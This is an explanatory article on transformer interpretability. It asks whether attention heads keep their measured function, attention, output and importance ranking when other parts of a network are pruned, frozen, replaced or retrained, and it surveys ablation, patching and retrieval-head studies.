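# Does an attention head keep its function when the rest of the network changes?

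## What does an attention head do, and what does it mean to say it has a function?

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. At each position in a text, the head selects some of the earlier positions and copies information from them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still study, has 144 heads; large models have thousands. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, label heads by what they appear to do and rank them by how much performance on a task drops without them. Engineers then use the rankings to choose which heads to delete, train further, or replace with something that needs less computation. Both groups rely on the labels and rankings staying accurate when the rest of the network changes. Whether they do depends partly on what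 "function" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, made up of several heads, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes a new vector for each token and adds it to the old one.

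The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers say that a head "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output to it.

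### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ when it reaches a given layer. (Real models rescale $x_i$ first, which changes nothing important below.) The head multiplies each $x_i$ by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, by taking their dot product, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights:

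$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights always sum to one, so a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and applies an output matrix:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

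The heads in a layer work independently, and the layer adds the sum of their outputs $h(x)_i$ to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same computation as the one textbooks usually describe, in which the layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix.

In the last formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it passes on from there. Training sets all four matrices, which then stay the same for every prompt, but where the head attends and what it passes on also depend on $x$. In the first layer, $x$ contains only the token and its position. In every later layer, it also contains whatever earlier components have added, which can affect the head through its queries, keys or values.

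Induction heads are the standard example of a head with a function. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token will come next again. Its own matrices can't find that earlier occurrence without keys that carry the identity of the preceding token. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a head in the first layer supplies that information.

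A much smaller model shows how much attention can depend on the input. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and two heads on short sequences such as "John Mary John", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. The model learned the task perfectly. Its second head attends to Mary and the final John in "John Mary John", but to John and the final Mary in "John Mary Mary". Adhikari then gave every name the same averaged vector without changing the weights. The first head's attention pattern looked the same, because that head had been tracking positions, but the second head now attended mostly to the position of the last name.

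### Three meanings of "function"

A claim about a head's function may concern what the head attends to (the weights $A_{ij}$), what it writes (the vector $h(x)_i$), or how it affects the model's output (how the prediction would differ if the head had done something else). Casual descriptions don't distinguish between these three, which often agree but can conflict.

Heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects on a model's output. The best-known study of a head-level mechanism, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It identified a circuit, a set of components that together carry out the task, made up of 26 heads. Three of these, the Name Mover Heads, attend strongly to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59. To test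 what these heads write, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at name tokens through each head's value and output matrices and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads attend to names in the same way but lower the attended name's logit, so attention maps alone would not distinguish them from the Name Mover Heads.

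It is even harder to tell from attention what a head contributes to the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review a debate that began in 2019, when several groups found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and that removing highly attended tokens often made little difference. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a recent example from number theory, a model whose input positions correspond to numbered coefficients. Position 31 has the largest causal effect on the model's output but gets almost no attention, and position 11, one of the two that get the most, is not among the ten most influential. Attention was a correct guide to the broad pattern, that the most influential positions are largely prime-numbered, but not to which primes matter most.

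### Attending, necessary, beneficial

Research on machine translation has turned these distinctions into measurements on single heads. English "it" becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German depending on the noun it refers to, and that noun may be in an earlier sentence. To test whether a model uses the earlier sentence, researchers give it several translations that differ in one word and check whether the correct one gets the highest probability. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, separate three notions of a head's function in this setting:

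- The head *attends* to a relation, such as pronoun to antecedent. The measure is its average attention weight on that relation.
- Its attending is *necessary*. Accuracy falls when the researchers force the weight down to 0.01.
- Its attending is *beneficial*. Accuracy rises when they force the weight up to 0.99.

The forcing works on the scores before softmax. Suppose the researchers want a token to give total weight $C$ to a set of $n$ target tokens. They leave the scores $s_k$ of all other tokens alone and set each target's score to

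$$\tilde{s} = \log\left(\frac{C}{n(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin \text{targets}} \exp(s_k)\right)$$

The targets' exponentials then add up to $C/(1-C)$ times those of the rest, so softmax gives them exactly the share $C$. If accuracy rises at 0.99, the added attention helped. A fall is harder to interpret, because the head may have had to stop attending to some other token it needed.

In EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model, the ninth head of layer 14 attends strongly from the German pronoun to the English one, and the ninth head of layer 24 attends strongly from certain auxiliary verbs to their cue in the preceding translation. Judged by what they attend to, both have an obvious function. Yet when Maka and colleagues set the attention to values from 0.01 to 0.99, accuracy did not change beyond statistical noise for either head. They suspect redundancy, since another head attends to nearly the same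 relation and may compensate for the change. Altering a head together with the one that may compensate for it would test this.

Conversely, some heads hardly attend to a relation, but forcing them to attend to it raises accuracy. The method for identifying them comes from an earlier study by the same group, *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024), which sorted heads by whether they attend to a relation and how accuracy responds when that attention changes. In one case, forcing such a head raised accuracy by up to two percentage points. Calling its attention to the relation "beneficial" therefore describes something the model could do but mostly does not. Training can produce part of this gain. In the 2026 study, forcing one head raised accuracy by 2.84 points, and training its query and key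 matrices to attend the same way raised it by 2.72. For another head, forcing raised accuracy by 3.58 points and training by only 1.00.

"Necessary" and "beneficial" both describe how the output depends on the head. Showing that a head is either one doesn't test what it writes, because the value and output matrices stay unchanged.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers measure a whole head's effect on the model's output by running the model without the head's contribution and comparing the result with a normal run. This is called ablation. Later layers still take the residual stream as input, so something must replace the missing contribution, and there are three common substitutes.

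Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. This is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts instead, and resample ablation uses its output on one other prompt. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, these two methods remove only the information that varies across the reference set. A head that signals "a name comes next" on every prompt in the set would therefore appear to have no effect under mean ablation, but might appear vital under zero ablation. Wang and colleagues chose their reference set with this in mind. They kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so the average preserved the grammar without the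 information that one name occurs twice.

Activation patching is the more general technique of running the model on one prompt while inserting a component's output from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching between them finds the components that handle the landmark and not those that handle, say, English grammar. Inserting a component's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, which amounts to resample ablation, tests whether the component is necessary to keep the answer "Rome". Inserting its output from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. If either of two heads can do the job alone, replacing one head's output changes nothing, so the first test makes both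 look unnecessary. The second test makes neither look sufficient when the job takes both heads, because restoring only one changes nothing.

Patching a head normally affects every later component that reads from it. Path patching sends the replacement output only to chosen components, while the rest receive the head's original output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states formally that patching a component is equivalent to patching all of its outgoing connections at once. Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify four earlier heads that feed the queries of the Name Mover Heads. When they patched those connections, the Name Mover Heads attended more to John and less to Mary.

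All these scores also depend on what the researcher measures at the output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that studies often leave implicit. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because components add to logits directly. The effect on probability is less consistent, since an extra two points of logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can miss a head's effect. In Adhikari's idealised two-head model, the first head writes roughly the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second writes roughly the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's. The first head therefore raises both names' logits equally and contributes nothing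 to the difference.

### Direct and total effect

When a head's output changes, later components receive a different input and may respond. Whether to count their response is a separate choice, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out the two options in the notation of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the logit of the model's top token on a given prompt, $a$ the component's normal output and $\tilde{a}$ the replacement. Then

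$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{with } \tilde{a},\ \text{later components free to respond}) - Y$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\text{with } \tilde{a},\ \text{all other components held at their original outputs}) - Y$$

Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. We can compute the direct effect without running the layers again. Because the final residual stream is a sum, we only need to apply the unembedding to the difference $\tilde{a} - a$, holding the final rescaling factor fixed.

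Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct logit, and when it is ablated, a later head adds 1 more than before. The direct effect of the ablation is −2 and the total effect is −1. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the two measures correlated poorly in most layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act through other components. In many other layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, partly because later components compensated for some of the loss without any retraining, which is called self-repair.

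The total effect thus depends on both the head and everything downstream of it. Kadem and Zheng conclude more generally that if the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, importance is not an inherent property of either. An importance score measured in the intact model is only a prediction of the component's importance in a changed model.

### Comparing two rankings

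Researchers can rank attention heads by giving each one a score. For a static ranking, they score the heads once, in the unmodified model, and use that ranking throughout. Re-scoring means computing the scores again after the modification, or after each step of it. Researchers mostly use two statistics to measure how well the original ranking still holds.

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, compares the whole order. Replace each score by its rank in its own list, with tied scores sharing their average rank, and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks, as *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) does for the layers of a model. Without ties this comes to

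$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of heads and $d_i$ the difference between head $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Top-$k$ overlap compares only the sets of the $k$ highest heads in each ranking, $A$ and $B$. It is either the fraction of heads the two sets share or their Jaccard similarity, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. Two top tens with eight heads in common have a Jaccard similarity of 8/12, or 0.67.

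Spearman's $\rho$ and top-ten overlap can disagree sharply. If the top ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads swap places with the next ten, so that rank 1 swaps with rank 11 and so on, $\rho$ is still 0.996 but the overlap is zero. If the top ten instead stay in place and the other 134 are shuffled at random, the overlap is perfect but $\rho$ averages about 0.19. So a high $\rho$ alone is weak reassurance for someone who plans to protect ten heads and delete others.

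The overlap between two top-ten lists of heads can be misleading. Two random sets of ten heads out of 144 share 0.7 heads on average, so a reported overlap needs a random baseline. Tied scores can also inflate the overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a top-ten Jaccard similarity of 0.666 between a dense model and a version with 75% of its weights set to zero. Much of that agreement came from a fixed rule for choosing among heads with equal scores, and the similarity fell sharply when the choice was random. The number of top heads compared, $k$, is also arbitrary. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) supplements the top-ten comparison with an effective number of heads, $(\sum s)^2 / \sum s^2$ for scores $s$. This equals 1 if a single head has all the importance and $n$ if all $n$ heads share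 it equally.

### Which function, under which change?

Four kinds of modification matter in practice. Engineers remove heads to make a model smaller. They freeze attention patterns, so that a head applies the same weights whatever the input. They replace the attention mechanism in some layers or heads with linear attention, a family of methods that use less computation by compressing earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. They also train the model further. When engineers remove or replace other heads without retraining, a surviving head keeps its four matrices and only its input changes. Further training can change both the matrices and the input. Freezing fixes which positions a head attends to, but what the head writes can still change because its values come from the residual stream. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) reports that, across 118 heads, the more a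 head's attention varied, the more the model's prediction error tended to grow when a fixed pattern replaced it ($\rho = 0.723$).

To test whether a head keeps its function, we can run the original and modified models on the same prompts and compare the head in each. We can check whether it still attends to the same tokens, writes the same vectors, has as large a direct or total effect on the output, and holds the same rank among the other heads. The answers to these questions can differ from one another, and for each of the four modifications.

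## How much does a head's measured role vary before the model is changed?

A head's label and rank can differ between two measurements of the same unmodified model, because they can depend on which prompts, tokens and score researchers use. If a head drops out of the top 32 after pruning, the pruning may be the cause, but the head might also have dropped out on a new sample of prompts without pruning. To tell these apart, we need to know how much the measurements vary while the weights stay the same. Retrieval heads are a good place to start, because several groups have scored them by different rules.

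### Two definitions of a retrieval head

A retrieval head finds a relevant item earlier in the context and brings it to the current position. The original detection method uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a short statement (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model for it. A head counts as copying an answer token if, when the model generates that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the needle. The head's score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that it copies.

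Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that this copying score misses heads that find a passage by its meaning. They give the model a set of documents and a question $q$, and add up a head's attention from the question's tokens to the tokens of the relevant documents, $D^*$:

$$\text{QRscore}(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} A_{ij}$$

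They then average over a set of questions, in one case 70 questions about long chat histories.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads. The top 32 by QRscore and the top 32 by the copying score have only 8 heads in common. To judge that number, suppose someone drew both lists at random. Each head in one list would have a 32 in 1,024 chance of being in the other, so the expected overlap is

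$$32 \times \frac{32}{1024} = 1$$

The top 32 heads by each score have eight in common, so three quarters of each list is missing from the other. Two random sets of $k$ heads out of $n$ share $k^2/n$ on average, and random lists of 32 would share eight or more heads only about twice in a million draws, so the two scores are clearly related. The top 64 lists share 32 heads, compared with an average of 4 by chance.

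Lists of top heads would differ somewhat even with a single definition. Zhang and colleagues computed the QRscore on three separate samples of 128 questions from one dataset, and any two of the top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads. In Qwen2.5-7B they shared 50 to 57. Changing the sample replaces about a fifth of the list, while changing the definition, along with its test data, replaces half. The heads that change with the sample seem to matter little, because all three lists scored between 49.7 and 49.9 on a standard benchmark when Zhang and colleagues used each one to reorder search results.

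The comparison between definitions changed both the formula and the data, so Zhang and colleagues also computed the QRscore on the needle test to separate the two effects. The 16 best heads from that list scored 46.8 at reordering shuffled search results. Heads chosen by the copying score on the needle test scored 43.4, and heads chosen by the QRscore on more realistic questions scored 47.5, so most of the improvement came from the formula. The QRscore also better identifies the heads that matter for the needle test itself. Ablating its top 32 heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail that test almost completely, while ablating the top 32 by the copying score reduced performance much less.

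### Scoring what a head writes

Both of these scores look only at attention. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score what the head writes instead. In their example, a passage connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model must answer a question with "Yuki". One head might attend strongly to "Eiffel Tower" but write a vector that has no effect on the logit of "Yuki", while another attends less strongly and writes a vector that raises it. For each earlier position $j$, they compute

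$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j\right)$$

where $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding for the correct token $y$. They add up $\phi_j$ over the needle and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of text elsewhere. The result is a direct effect, limited to what the head takes from the needle.

They tested the new score on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the question and the needle need not share any words. Qwen3-8B's answers had an average overlap of 0.401 with the reference answers. Ablating the top 50 heads by the new score reduced this to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 by the copying score reduced it to 0.292. The copying score is poorly suited to NoLiMa. Its best head averages 0.97 on the ordinary needle test but 0.03 on NoLiMa, mainly because the score requires a matching token, which these passages rarely contain.

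But no score identified the most damaging heads in every case. When Gema and colleagues replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight and kept the rest of the method, ablating the selected heads did less damage in Qwen3-8B but more in Gemma-3-27B. On questions that require combining several paragraphs, ablating the heads with the highest copying scores did the most harm in three of six models. The new score also agrees poorly with activation patching. The two top tens share 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B, which is far above chance (about 0.1 for Qwen3-8B) but still leaves most of the heads different. This may be partly because patching normally measures total effects, while $\phi_j$ measures only direct ones. Gema and colleagues recommend treating their top heads as important collectively rather than individually.

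### From one token to the next

All these scores average over many tokens. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying rule to one generated token at a time. Their needle was a random string of letters and digits, which the model could not have memorized. At each step, a head counted as active if the token it attended to most was in the needle and matched the token the model generated.

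In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once. The sets of active heads at consecutive steps had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.28. Their similarity to a static list of the 20 heads with the highest average scores was 0.35. In four other models, similarity ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 for consecutive steps and from 0.18 to 0.46 for the static list.

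The active heads change from token to token, but they appear to stay mostly within a fixed pool of 100. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that even a longer static list would miss most of the active heads, because the Jaccard similarity between the list and the active heads falls to 0.12 when the list grows to 100. But thirteen heads can't have a similarity above 0.13 with a list of 100, even if the list contains all thirteen. Since the union of the two sets has at least 100 members, an average similarity of 0.1236 requires an average of at least 12.4 shared heads. If that average and the average of thirteen active heads cover the same steps, about 95% of the active heads were in the top 100. The same calculation gives at least 89% in each of the five models.

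The all-or-nothing rule probably exaggerates the changes, since a slight shift in attention from one token to another can make a head count as inactive. But the changes are partly predictable. A small network given only the model's final hidden state predicted which heads were active at the same step with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Lin and colleagues also ablated the active heads at each step and had the model generate the token again. This did far more damage than ablating the same average number of heads from the static list or at random. The comparison favors the active heads, because the researchers picked them after seeing which token the model would produce. As they ablated more of these heads, an average of between 4.5 and 7 heads from the static top 20 became active for the first time, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.

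The active heads also varied on questions that require combining several facts. Lin and colleagues measured this by the share of attention on the supporting facts. They then used five heads to decide which parts of the context the model could see. Predicting the best heads at each step gave an F1 score of 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.51 for a static list. In three other models the gain was below 0.02, and in Llama-3.2-3B the static list was better. An average over steps may therefore be good enough for many practical purposes, even though it doesn't describe any single step well.

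### The same facts with a different instruction

What a head responds to can also depend on the prompt's instruction. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about a small diagram, such as "Fact 1: there is an arrow from A to B", then told them to report whether one of the arrows was present. To find which fact a head responds to, they switched one fact at a time between "present" and "absent" and measured how much the head's output changed.

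They then changed the task without changing the prompt. They took the average difference in the residual stream between runs with instructions about fact 2 and runs with instructions about fact 1, and added it at an early layer while the written instruction was still about fact 1. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B both switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Random edits changed no answers.

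Mohapatra and Bassett followed two later heads in each model through this switch. Fact 2's share of their response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen. Large switches were typical of heads in the late layers. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch from one fact to the other, the median late head scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. Restoring the original output of either of the two heads reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither was responsible for much of the switch on its own.

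A head's effect on later components also varies with the task. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, Mohapatra and Bassett nudged one head's output by a fixed amount and measured the response in later layers. The effect on one later head was −0.0145 when the question was whether a path led from A through B to C, and 0.001 when it was whether an arrow led directly from A to C. The effect on another later head was more than twice as large for the second question. It is less clear whether the task changes a head's effects on other components more than it changes the head's effect on the answer. When Mohapatra and Bassett compared only heads, the effects on other components varied more in two models and less in two others.

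These are artificial prompts, but something similar happens with ordinary sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John sentences to trace, for a single prompt, which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups that depended mainly on the order of the names, and the signals heads received differed systematically between groups. When they translated the task into other languages, the models used many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A head can therefore attend to the right name in two prompts because of different input signals, and a change elsewhere in the network might disrupt one case but not the other.

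### Most heads mix several operations

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, checked whether a head does only one thing, as a label such as "previous-token head" suggests. He ran passages from four novels through Mistral-7B and assigned the attention of each of its 1,024 heads to twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to an earlier occurrence of the current token, or to distant content words. He excluded the 60% of attention that went to "sinks", tokens such as the start-of-text marker that absorb surplus attention.

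Oskin classified 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. For the median head, the largest operation accounted for 23% of the remaining attention. These results depend partly on how finely the operations are divided. Counting distant function words and punctuation as a thirteenth operation raised the number of mixed heads from 18 to 91, and merging the operations into four families turned 191 heads into nearly pure local heads. He measured attention on 2,048-token passages of fiction and did not ablate any heads, so the results show where heads attend but not which operation matters most to the output.

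Labels based on a head's largest operation are therefore fragile. If a head gives 23% of its attention to distant content and 21% to the previous token, a shift of two or three points changes its label but barely changes its attention. Comparing the full set of shares before and after a modification avoids this problem.

### Strong evidence for a head, weak evidence for its role

A head can pass several causal tests without revealing what it computes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and adding clock times. He looked for four kinds of evidence:

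- *Necessity.* Ablating the head damages one task more than others.
- *Decodability.* A simple classifier can read the task or the requested operation from the head's output.
- *Reversibility.* After ablation, restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- *Transfer.* Inserting the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model perform the inserted operation.

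Ablating five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then took this head's output from a prompt that asked for addition and inserted it into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. The corresponding increase was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head's output seems to carry general information about its prompt rather than the operation in particular.

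Quirke's summary lists eight heads or sets of heads that were necessary, decodable and reversible on the prompt side, but none of them transferred an operation cleanly. He ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method may also fail to detect some transferable states. When he inserted a vector known to represent a task into a prompt that did not specify one, the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task.

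The failed transfers show that ablation and repair are not enough to establish that a head selects addition, though they don't rule out that some head carries an operation. Unless researchers establish such a role in the original model, they can't test whether a modification has destroyed it, only whether the head is still necessary or still holds the same information.

### Roles that hold up

Other measurements are much more stable. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) reports on heads whose attention separates relevant from irrelevant search results. The researchers selected the top eight heads using general questions, then repeated the selection with biomedical, scientific, financial and fact-checking material. The new lists had six of their eight heads in common, and shared as many as seven with the original list. Lists selected using two samples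 of 1,000 questions from the same source differed by one head on average, and the replacement behaved much like the head it replaced.

Most heads in Mistral-7B are diffuse, but some specialized heads can be identified consistently across different text. Oskin split his text in half and, on each half, selected 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word. Thirteen heads appeared in both lists, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. All thirteen were in layers 15 to 22.

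*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies the heads behind contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor words already in its prompt. In both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, searches limited to narrow types of word relation found 79 of the 80 heads that a general search also found. Results carried over between sentence templates too, though less well for some relations than for others. A measure of the intervention's success fell from 1.67 to 1.49 for associated words and from 1.72 to 0.97 for category relations.

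Some apparent changes of role come from the search method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches on equally common tokens. Connections found for one frequency group also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search removes connections one by one, so when several routes can do the same job, small differences in the data can determine which one remains.

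When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, the same tests correctly distinguished the rules. Their results concern connections between components, not the roles of single heads, but they are a reason not to conclude that a modified model performs the task differently just because its list of components has changed.

Models that run the same layers several times in a row also provide evidence, because each repetition gives the same heads a new input, much as a change earlier in the network would. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compares how much a head's attention behavior changes between repetitions with how much two different heads differ. A ratio of 0 means the head's role is fixed, and a ratio of 1 means the head has no identity of its own. In every model, a statistical test rejected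 the hypothesis that heads had no stable identity, but a head could pass this test even if its behavior changed considerably.

### Ruling out other explanations

Suppose an engineer prunes Llama-3.1-8B, recomputes the QRscore on new questions, and finds 52 of the original top 64 heads still in the top 64. Two samples of questions give about the same overlap in the intact model, so this result is not evidence that pruning changed the heads. An overlap of 32 would be too low to explain by sampling noise, but switching from the QRscore to the copying score produces that overlap without any pruning. The engineer therefore needs to use the same score before and after pruning, and to repeat the measurement on several samples of questions to see how much the top 64 varies within each model.

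Even when given the same prompts, the modified model may generate different text. Since the active heads vary from token to token, the two models would then be scored on different tokens. Running both over the same fixed text avoids this. Filtering the questions can also make the scores hard to compare. Gema and colleagues score heads only on questions that the model answers correctly, which is reasonable for a single model. But a damaged model answers fewer questions correctly, so its scores would come from a different and probably easier set. Using only questions that both models answer correctly would remove the mismatch, but it would also leave out the cases where the modification did most harm.

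Finally, a head's score can depend on the formula used. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* gives the example of dividing a head's attention to relevant documents by its attention to irrelevant ones. When the denominator is close to zero, a tiny change in attention can move the head to the top of the ranking. Other choices can also affect the ranking, such as whether to score the tokens of the final answer or of the reasoning before it. If a head's rank falls on one score but not on another, the finding applies only to what the first score measures.

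## How can a change elsewhere in the network alter what a head does?

A change elsewhere in a network can alter an attention head's effect on the model's output in four ways. It can change the residual stream that the head reads from, and so the head's queries, keys or values. It can change the later components that respond to the head's output. It can change the overall size of the residual stream, which the model rescales before each layer, so that the same head output has a larger or smaller effect. Finally, if the change involves training, it can alter the head's own weight matrices. Not all of these change where the head attends or what it writes.

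### Changed queries, keys and values

Suppose an earlier component's output at some position changes by a vector $\Delta$. If we ignore rescaling and the responses of the layers in between, the head's query, key and value at that position change by $W_Q\Delta$, $W_K\Delta$ and $W_V\Delta$. Elhage and colleagues call these dependencies query, key and value composition.

A new query or key changes the head's attention weights, and usually what it writes. A new value changes only the information that the head moves, as Adhikari points out, so an attention map would not reveal the change. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes an example in Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John circuit. A head in layer 3 attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence, and it supplies part of the values of a head in layer 7. If we cut only that connection, the layer-7 head would attend to the same tokens but write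 something different.

A head's attention can also change without affecting its output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If a change upstream eliminates the score of one of the first two tokens, softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1.

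Two heads with the same label can depend on different inputs. The usual induction head needs keys that carry the identity of the preceding token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another kind, whose query depends on an earlier head. That earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and records its position, and the induction head then attends to the position just after it. Deleting the heads that attend to the preceding token could disable the usual kind but not the other.

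To find out which input is responsible for a change, we can split the change exactly. If $q$ and $k$ are the original query and key and $q'$ and $k'$ the new ones, the attention score changes by

$$q' \cdot k' - q \cdot k = q' \cdot (k' - k) + (q' - q) \cdot k$$

The head's output splits in the same way into a part due to new values and a part due to new attention weights. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies this split to models into which researchers had injected a concept. In every model, removing the terms for new keys and values lowered the accuracy of the model's reports more than removing the terms for new queries and attention weights. The split favors keys and values, because $q' \cdot (k' - k)$ includes the part of the change that arises only when query and key change together.

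### The right kind of token from the wrong context

Losing one input can remove part of a head's behavior and leave the rest. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The sequences repeated fixed chunks of a few random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. Because c comes before a in one chunk and before b in another, a head that attends equally to every token that has followed c can't predict the next token. Some induction heads in later layers solved this within the prompt by attending mainly to tokens that had followed c in the same kind of chunk.

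Saanum and colleagues then ablated a single head in layer 13 that makes every token attend to the one before it, and measured the effect on an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right context. If the ablated head only passed on the identity of the previous token, as the standard account of induction heads suggests, the induction head should have become worse at finding successors. They conclude that the ablated head helps to pass on wider context, since several heads that each attend one token back can together carry information further. Other heads may have continued to supply the identity of the previous token, which would explain why the induction head still attended mostly to successors.

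The induction head's matrices stayed the same throughout. A researcher who used only the standard test for induction heads would probably still give it that label and miss the change. The test repeats a string of random tokens once, so each token has only one earlier successor and the head doesn't have to choose between contexts.

### Linear attention can build the query

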